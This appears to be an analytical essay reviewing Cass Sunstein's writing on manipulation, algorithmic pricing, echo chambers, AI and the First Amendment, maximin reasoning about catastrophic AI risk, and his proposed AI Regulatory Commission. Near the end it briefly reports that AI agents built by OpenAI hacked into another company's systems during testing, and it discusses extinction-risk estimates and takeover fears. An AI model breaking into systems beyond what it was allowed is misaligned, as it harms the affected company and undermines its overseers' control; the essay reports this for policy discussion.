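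Sunstein has spent more effort on another complaint, that nudges are too feeble and distract governments from stronger measures. In *Nudging and Its Discontents* (2026), he replies that his office issued more than 2,000 regulations under Obama, most of which had nothing to do with nudging, and that nobody thinks governments should only nudge. He also says that some nudges have huge effects, though Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) found an average effect of only 1.4 percentage points in 126 trials by American nudge units, against 8.7 in trials from academic journals. Sunstein expects AI to make governments much better at nudging, usually for good. If he is right, the Cosmos Institute's complaint will become more important and the one about weakness less so.

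### What counts as manipulation

Whether an engine is helpful or harmful depends partly on what counts as manipulation. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) applied the word to influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the opening chapter of his book *Manipulation*, keeps the idea but changes the emphasis, describing influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice." Coercion differs from manipulation because it works openly, through threats. Lying requires a statement that the speaker does not believe. A hotel that advertises a room at $200 and mentions $90 of compulsory fees only later may not have lied, but it has kept the guest from thinking about the real price.

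Graphic warnings on cigarette packs, one of the examples Sunstein uses in *Manipulation* to test readers' intuitions, are a harder case. The pictures are meant to frighten, and fear can keep people from thinking. But nothing about them is hidden, and a smoker who had never taken lung cancer seriously may deliberate better after seeing one. Applying the definition of manipulation therefore requires evidence of how the pictures affect smokers' thinking, and the effect may differ from one smoker to another.

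Sunstein can accept this because he separates whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong. A doctor might be right to manipulate a patient into giving up a dangerous habit, and Sunstein could say the same of the warnings if they save enough lives. He concedes that the two questions are not entirely separate, since a definition of manipulation that mentions respect already contains part of the reason manipulation is usually wrong.

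### A right not to be manipulated

In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), Sunstein offers two grounds for a moral right not to be manipulated, and people can accept the right on either one. For followers of Kant, manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. For those who care about welfare, it replaces a person's choice with that of an outsider who lacks her knowledge of her own life.

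Sunstein is more cautious about the law, because a general ban on manipulation would be vague and would cover much ordinary advertising. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) recommends starting with the worst practices, those that take people's money or time without their real consent, such as hidden terms and automatic enrollment in programs that cost money. He compares the right not to be manipulated to the right to privacy, which was new and vague around 1900 and became more definite as lawyers applied it to particular wrongs.

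In *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that hidden terms were simply fraud. Sunstein answered that they were almost fraud, but not quite, because people could still find them. Existing law leaves a smaller gap than his answer implies. American regulators already pursue unfair as well as deceptive practices, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Since May 2025 a federal rule has also required hotels to include mandatory fees in their advertised prices. A new right would make such cases easier to win, but it would extend the law to few new practices.

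The right not to be manipulated could add more in AI than in other areas, but it is also hardest to define there. The first test case in Sunstein's book is a social media platform whose AI learns which videos each user will click on and builds a feed around them, until some teenagers seem addicted. The platform hasn't lied to these users or hidden a fee from them. Whether the feed is manipulative depends on whether it bypasses their judgment or simply gives them what they like, and most feeds probably do both to some extent.

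Sunstein introduces the danger with a 2012 Facebook experiment on 689,003 users. The company showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, and each group's own posts shifted the same way as its feed. He concludes that Facebook had power over its users' emotions, but that power was slight, at least in that week. Removing positive posts lowered the share of positive words in people's own posts by about a tenth of a percentage point.

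Chatbots seem to be more persuasive, though not always in the way Sunstein's definition of manipulation would suggest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on about 77,000 people. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion only a little. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A person who weighs a dozen claims is deliberating, even if several are false. The harm is closer to misinformation than to trickery, and a right not to be manipulated might not cover it.

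The European Union has gone further than Sunstein's first step. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers much more than hidden terms, and it leaves regulators to decide what "manipulative" means. Sunstein wanted to begin with particular practices because the term is hard to define.

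### Personalized prices

Sunstein and the Harvard law professor Oren Bar-Gill explain more exactly when consumers lose in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023), which the two expanded into a book, *Algorithmic Harm* (2025). Sellers increasingly use algorithms to predict what each person will pay. Whether that hurts the buyer depends on why she is willing to pay that price.

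Suppose a product is worth 100 to each of two buyers. The first knows this, but the second, misled by optimism or poor information, thinks it is worth 150. If the seller charges everyone 90, both buyers gain 10. A seller who can predict what each will pay might instead charge the first buyer 95 and the second 145. The first would then gain 5 and the second would lose 45. Compared with the uniform price, personalized pricing would leave the first buyer 5 worse off and the second 55 worse off.

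Personalized prices can also help consumers. Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024) reports that Bar-Gill accepts charging richer customers more if poorer ones pay less, because more people can then afford the product. He objects to charging someone more because she "suffered from a greater cognitive bias." But personalized prices can also benefit some buyers who underestimate a product's value. Someone who thinks a product worth 100 is worth only 60 would never pay 90, but might buy it at a personalized price of 55 and gain 45.

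The example assumes a seller with little competition. If a rival offered the same product for 110, the second buyer would buy from the rival, and her loss would shrink to 10. Competition protects her less when every seller benefits from her mistake, since none of them gains by telling her the product is worth only 100.

Evidence on actual prices is consistent with the general account but does not test its claim about bias. Using a pricing experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) estimated that personalized prices would raise profits by 19 percent compared with the most profitable single price. Customers as a whole would be worse off, although more than 60 percent of them would pay less. These customers were businesses hiring staff, and they probably misjudge the value of a job advertisement less than tired consumers misjudge the value of an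 extended warranty.

Bar-Gill and his co-authors propose three kinds of remedy:

- better disclosure about products, so that fewer buyers hold the mistaken beliefs that algorithms exploit;
- transparency about the algorithms themselves, including methods for working out why a model set a particular price;
- in some cases, direct regulation of how firms design and use their algorithms, to stop them from exploiting ignorance or bias.

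Since November 2025, New York has used a simple form of transparency, requiring many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. The notice may make the second buyer suspicious, but it does not tell her that she has overvalued the product. Direct regulation would address her mistake, but a regulator would have to work out how much of her 150 valuation is a mistake and how much is taste. In *Algorithmic Harm*, a reply to critics of the book, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) acknowledge that their preferred approaches face feasibility problems and that banning personalization would also have drawbacks. A trustworthy choice engine might help the second buyer more than either disclosure or direct regulation, because it could tell her what the product is worth before she pays.

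### Echo chambers

Sunstein's concern about personalization began with news. In *Republic.com* (2001), he warned that people would soon filter what they read so thoroughly that each would have a private newspaper, the "Daily Me." He argued that a democracy needs people to come across topics and opinions they did not choose, and to have some experiences that most citizens share. He feared group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. In 2005 he and two colleagues tested this in Colorado, with separate discussion groups in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the Boulder residents moved to the left and the Colorado Springs residents to the right.

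*#Republic* (2017) applies the argument to social media, where an algorithm does much of the filtering. Sunstein suggested that Facebook might offer buttons that show users opposing views or things they would not have chosen. He had earlier considered requiring partisan websites to link to opposing ones, but gave up the idea.

Experiments on the platforms have tended to count against the echo chamber theory. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to spend a month following an account that posted messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats hardly changed. During the 2020 election campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of more than 23,000 Facebook users for three months. They found no measurable effect on polarization. Three months may be too short to undo years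 of sorting, and changing some users' feeds cannot show what would happen if everyone's changed. Still, the results offer little support for the opposing-views button.

The hostility of posts may affect politics more than whether readers agree with them. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of about 1,250 users of X for ten days in 2024. Showing people fewer posts that expressed partisan hatred made them about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect. This supports Sunstein's broader claim that the design of a feed affects politics, though he emphasized a different mechanism.

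### Lies, deepfakes and the rights of AI

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what the government can do about any of this. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that even deliberate lies have some constitutional protection. In *Liars* (2021), Sunstein proposes that the government may restrict a false statement only if it threatens serious harm that officials cannot prevent by means less restrictive of speech. He would consider whether the speaker lied or made an honest mistake, and how grave, likely and imminent the harm is.

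A fabricated video of a candidate confessing to a crime, released the night before an election, would cause serious, likely and imminent harm, and its maker would know it was false. A ban might still fail the test if a clear label would prevent most of the damage. The case for any restriction would be weaker if the video appeared two years before the election, because the candidate would have time to answer it. In the 2025 interview, Sunstein said the law might well restrict deepfakes that mislead people about someone in a way that is libelous or close to it. Courts may be less willing to allow restrictions. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds.

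When a machine produces falsehoods by itself, a further question is whether anyone's rights are involved. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, says that AI has no more right to free speech than a toaster. But if only speakers had free speech rights, Congress could validly forbid bots to speak ill of the president, a result he calls "abhorrent."

Sunstein's solution is to look at the rights of the people who use, make or hear the AI. Someone who uses AI to write a speech is a speaker, and the company that makes the AI may be one too. When the AI acts with no human direction, he relies on the rights of its audience. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government had refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist, who as a foreigner abroad had no First Amendment rights. The Supreme Court recognized that the American professors who wanted to hear him had such rights,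 although it upheld the refusal. On this reasoning, a ban on bots that criticize the president would violate the rights of the people who want to read the criticism.

Speech that the Constitution does not protect is still unprotected when an AI produces it. ChatGPT once wrote Sunstein an advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, and the government could forbid a company to publish it. Liability is harder to settle when an AI produces something unlawful that its makers neither intended nor foresaw. A court could order them to stop it if they are able to, but whether they should pay damages might depend on how careless they had been. Sunstein compares their liability to a manufacturer's liability for a defective product.

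Relying on audiences' rights is a problem because almost everything a chatbot produces has an audience. If a user's wish to read something is enough to bring in the First Amendment, denying rights to the AI makes little practical difference, and companies can invoke their users' rights against rules meant to protect those users. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights but declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Sunstein's right not to be manipulated would face the same defense. It would be safest in commercial cases, where the Constitution already allows the government to forbid misleading advertising, and much less safe when applied to a chatbot that manipulates people about politics.

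## Maximin, catastrophe and an AI regulator, 2020 to 2026

Courts and consumer agencies have long experience with fraud, hidden fees and libel, but none with a catastrophe caused by an AI system. Sunstein doubts that anyone can say how likely such a catastrophe is, and cost-benefit analysis normally needs that probability.

Under Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk in 1921, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. If they cannot list the outcomes either, they face ignorance. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) adds an intermediate case, bounded uncertainty, in which officials might know only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent.

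### Deciding without probabilities

Some decisions can be made without knowing any probabilities. Suppose a new technology would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, and nobody knows where in that range they will fall. A ban would be a mistake, because even the lowest figure leaves a gain of $100 million. Sunstein suggests that fracking and certain uses of AI might have figures like these. The method is breakeven analysis, which means working out how large the benefits must be to cover the costs and then judging whether they are likely to be that large. He had recommended it to financial regulators in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015), for cases where important figures are missing.

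The example works because even its worst case shows a gain. If the costs could be anything from zero to $900 billion, or could include human extinction, and the benefits anything from zero to $2 trillion, breakeven analysis gives no answer. Sunstein also rejects treating all the outcomes as equally likely, since officials have no more reason to believe that than any other assumption. They could wait for better information, but waiting may lead to deaths, and they can't calculate how many without that information.

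### When maximin makes sense

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein discusses the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. He calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it will probably leave people worse off, but he describes four conditions that make it attractive. In the first, the worst outcome is very bad and not improbable. In the second, it is highly improbable but so bad that its expected cost is still large. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend eliminating the danger in both cases, so maximin adds little. The third condition is a "fat tail," in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, which Sunstein emphasizes in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). He argues there that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst outcome is disastrous.

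He relies on the philosopher John Rawls for the fourth condition. Rawls, who used maximin to defend his principles of justice, thought the rule plausible when the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle in 2006. In his example, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, you should choose B, because you give up at most $50 and avoid the risk of being killed. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein sees a difficulty in this, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability.

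Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met the three conditions, and the political theorist Jon Elster had earlier applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein says that the crops and nuclear power now look badly dated as examples, but that the general ideas matter more than the applications. He passes over this too quickly, because if careful philosophers chose the wrong technologies, officials may too, and the argument does little to help them recognize the right ones.

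### Objections to maximin

One objection is that the argument is trivial, because people should obviously pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Sunstein agrees that real disputes are seldom so easy. Removing the worst case for every pandemic risk, for example, might mean keeping everyone at home indefinitely. Officials therefore need to know whether to follow maximin when it requires large sacrifices, and Rawls's second condition excludes those cases.

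Sunstein replaces that condition with a comparison. Suppose one option has outcomes ranging from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first, because −5 is better than −6. This avoids 1 unit of extra loss but gives up as many as 5 units of extra gain. That is a poor choice if the extra loss hardly matters and the extra gain matters a lot, but it may be a good one if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death.

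A regulator might face a technology that could lose society $10 million a year or gain it $2 billion, compared with a ban. The maximin rule would require a ban, which Sunstein probably would not support. He describes weighing the possible loss against the possible gain as a crude form of cost-benefit analysis that works without probabilities, as long as officials can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. He also warns that a society facing many uncertain catastrophes could spend so much on removing the first that it had nothing left to address a serious harm with a 90 percent chance.

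Economists also objected to Rawls that only a person with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. No sensible person would refuse a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001 percent chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that this example supplies the probabilities, whereas maximin is for people who do not have them. He concedes that the objection has some force under bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, strict maximin would still require them to eliminate it whatever the cost.

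The most basic objection is that true uncertainty does not exist. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) applies this to government. A person at a crosswalk must either cross or stay put, and an official who does nothing about a threat has also made a choice that implies a probability.

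Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, Snow and Finley, and that the dogs still face uncertainty. He borrows an example from Elster, who said that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the number.

Sunstein is right that making a choice does not give anyone knowledge. But Phillips-Robins's more practical objection, which the Labrador example does not address, is that no policy removes every chance of a terrible pandemic. An official looking for an option that rules out the worst case will find none, and maximin does not tell her how much to spend on reducing the risk of such a pandemic.

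Breakeven analysis can help here if the official applies it to the probability instead of the benefits. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that figure, a precaution costing $100 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 6,000. The official only has to judge whether the precaution would plausibly reduce the chance by that much, which she can do without knowing the chance itself. Such calculations can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough, so Phillips-Robins wants agencies to give a convincing argument in words as well.

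Sunstein accepts that pure uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation and that officials can usually give at least a range. But he says the exceptions matter because "we are living with some of them."

### Does AI qualify?

Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. People who derive probabilities from observed frequencies have none to use here, and he implies that Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, could do no better. He also warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more." Yet in his last paragraph he includes AI among the threats that justify strong protective measures, even if they turn out to be excessive, when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn.

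These positions are compatible if strong measures can stop short of eliminating every worst case. A government could require companies to test their models and protect them from theft without losing most of AI's benefits. The positions are harder to reconcile with Sunstein's own test. He thinks maximin makes most sense when the options offer similar gains and following it does not lead to very large losses. By his account, a strict precaution against AI meets neither condition. He admits that the hardest cases call for a judgment that decision theory cannot provide.

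"So be it" is also a surprising conclusion from Sunstein, who coined the term "opportunity benefits" for what patients lose while regulators delay a drug. Excessive precaution about AI would harm patients in the same way if AI would have found a treatment sooner.

This may be partly because he adapted an older argument. In *Laws of Fear* he wrote that one reason for aggressive measures against global warming would be that the risks are potentially catastrophic and science cannot assign probabilities to the worst cases. In 2024 he repeated the sentence almost word for word, but about AI. But cutting emissions mostly means paying more for energy, while restricting AI could also delay medical advances and better defenses against other disasters.

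Sunstein's work on irreversible harm offers a better argument. Most of AI's benefits could still arrive after a delay, but extinction would be permanent and would destroy those benefits too. This supports slowing AI down more than abandoning it, though anyone who died during the delay would lose the benefits permanently.

### Precaution and its critics

Some legal scholars apply maximin to AI with fewer reservations. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, calls AI a "prime example" of a technology that suits the rule. Tokson also thinks people can roughly estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that humanity dies out as a result. Each has some precedent, such as programs that outplay people at chess and the many species that humans have driven to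 extinction.

The results depend heavily on the inputs. Invented figures of 50, 20 and 20 percent give a 2 percent chance of extinction, while 90, 50 and 50 percent give 22.5 percent. The method also makes maximin less necessary, because even the lower result would justify large precautions under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In an article from Stanford's business school, Stanford GSB (2026), the economist Charles Jones argues that a 1 percent risk would be enough. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh cited Sunstein on uncertainty in a May 2026 lecture, published by the Australian Treasury (2026). But he argued that governments should keep using cost-benefit analysis for extinction risks because it makes them account for the size of the loss.

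Tokson relies partly on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more. In the best-known survey of the time, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), between 38 and 51 percent of researchers did so, depending on the wording of the question. That level of concern is still remarkable, but it is a bare majority at most. In a longer article, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin conclude that governments should regulate AI as a technology, starting at the research stage, instead of regulating only its uses.

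Critics of precaution prefer the narrower approach. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that risk frameworks based on precaution do not suit systems like ChatGPT, and recommends case-based rules for specific applications. The International Center for Law & Economics cites Sunstein's work on uncertainty to argue that regulators should hold back while information accumulates. His argument about the value of waiting does not clearly support delaying protections, because in his wetland example the government postpones the development while it learns more.

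The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the extinction estimates altogether. Tokson quotes them as saying that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and oppose treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Sunstein shares their doubts about the numbers but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because he sees the lack of a probability as a reason to consider precautions. The more important disagreement is about what could happen, because if AI is a normal technology, its worst outcome is much less bad and maximin loses most of its appeal. Sunstein's essay does little to settle this, since he reports that some people fear extinction but doesn't examine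 whether they are right.

### The AI Regulatory Commission

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) argues that the United States needs a new agency, the AIRC, "and it needs it now." He published the proposal on September 11, 2026, as sixteen short notes, which he called preliminary, incomplete and tentative.

He would give the commission power to investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, make binding rules and impose civil penalties. Courts could review the rules and penalties. The commission could also issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats," and exchange information with similar bodies abroad. Congress might require it to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein is undecided about licensing and about making AI companies pay for the commission, and marks both ideas "not clear."

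Cost-benefit analysis plays a surprisingly small part in the plan. The law "might generally require" the commission to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules, and would explain how in a sentence or two. The word "generally" allows exceptions when nobody can estimate the probabilities. OIRA, Sunstein's old office, would probably also review the rules, since a February 2025 executive order extended its review to independent agencies.

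Sunstein's earlier work would be most useful in designing the emergency power, but he says little about how that power should operate. Because the threat need only be imminent *or* catastrophic, the commission could apparently act against a disaster that is neither close nor likely. Sunstein criticized Vice President Cheney's one percent doctrine for ignoring what the response might cost. But his notes on emergency orders don't require the threat to meet a threshold of plausibility, or the commission to compare the harm with the cost of preventing it, although judicial review, which he would "probably" include, might constrain the commission somewhat.

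The main legal obstacle is making the AIRC independent. In principle, Sunstein favors a five-member commission whose members the president could not fire without good cause, to reduce political pressure. But he writes that the Supreme Court has thrown independent agencies "into the constitutional garbage heap," except for the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others. He thinks Congress probably lacks the power to make the AIRC independent, and suggests that a president could publicly promise not to fire its members without cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, and a president would be most tempted to break it when the commission was about to restrain a favored company.

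He gives current risks and growing public concern as his two reasons for urgency. There was evidence of both. In July, AI agents that OpenAI had created hacked into another company's systems. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes a meeting in New Jersey the day after Sunstein's proposal, where voters asked their congresswoman about self-improving machines taking over the world. Sunstein has spent decades warning governments against following public fear, so it is odd for him to cite public concern, unless he means that a trusted regulator would help to calm it.

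The summer's incidents also suggest a gap in the plan. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that they occurred during research and testing, before the companies had released the models. Requiring a license to sell a model would have come too late to prevent them. Sunstein does not say when the commission should step in, though its powers to investigate and make rules could cover development if Congress wrote them broadly enough.

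Congress already had narrower proposals. According to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. The same article includes a warning that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting problems voluntarily. The AIRC would face the same problem because it would both collect reports and impose penalties.

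Licensing is less hypothetical than Sunstein's hesitation implies. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* argued that an executive order on supposedly voluntary testing had created compulsory approval in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few companies at the government's request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, calling the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." A statute with published standards and a right of appeal might restrict companies less than this arrangement does.

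Sunstein's first model for the AIRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which critics have long blamed for making reactors slow and expensive to build. In 2024 Congress told the commission to stop limiting nuclear energy unnecessarily. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests avoiding a repeat of that history by building up government now without overregulating in the short term. The AIRC's powers to investigate and demand reports fit this advice better than licensing would. They may also have better political prospects. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that members of the newly elected Congress want strong AI regulation, but that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers a light touch.

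### Regulating without China

On September 17, Sunstein (2026) argued in *AI Regulation and the China Question* that China's policy is mostly irrelevant to AI regulation that prevents harm within the United States. He was answering the many opponents of regulation who say that it makes no sense unless China regulates too. Nobody says that the United States should have no Clean Air Act until China passes one, because American pollution harms Americans. Likewise, AI companies are already liable for fraud, trespass and libel, whatever Chinese law provides. A commission that extended such protections to cybersecurity, for example, would also be preventing domestic harm.

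He applies the same reasoning to climate change, where American emissions cuts benefit Americans even if other countries do nothing. He adds that benefits to foreigners should count too. He is more favorable to acting alone here than in 2007, when he defended the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. He still wants an agreement with China, and thinks unilateral action might encourage one. He concludes that the commission would be a good idea if it protected against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests. A rule against AI-driven cyberattacks could fail this test if it also held back the AI that defends against them.

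In a comment below the essay, Matt Reardon objected that the current debate is about a different kind of regulation. He argued that people want rules strong enough to make them feel secure against existential risk, and that those rules would restrict the same work that might give one country a decisive lead. Sunstein's examples do not address this objection. The harm from fraud in Ohio is confined to the state, but an uncontrollable AI built in China could kill Americans however well Washington regulated its own companies.

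The United States could still reduce the danger by acting alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that American and Chinese developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, for a combined chance of 9.75 percent. If regulation cuts the American chance to 1 percent, the combined chance falls to just under 6 percent, even if China does nothing. The improvement disappears only if American restraint raises the Chinese chance above about 8.8 percent, perhaps by letting less careful developers reach dangerous capabilities first.

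The example leaves out the other part of Reardon's objection, that the country that falls behind may lose permanently even without a catastrophe. Sunstein allows for this by requiring that regulation not endanger American interests, but he does not explain how a commission could tell in advance which rules would endanger them.
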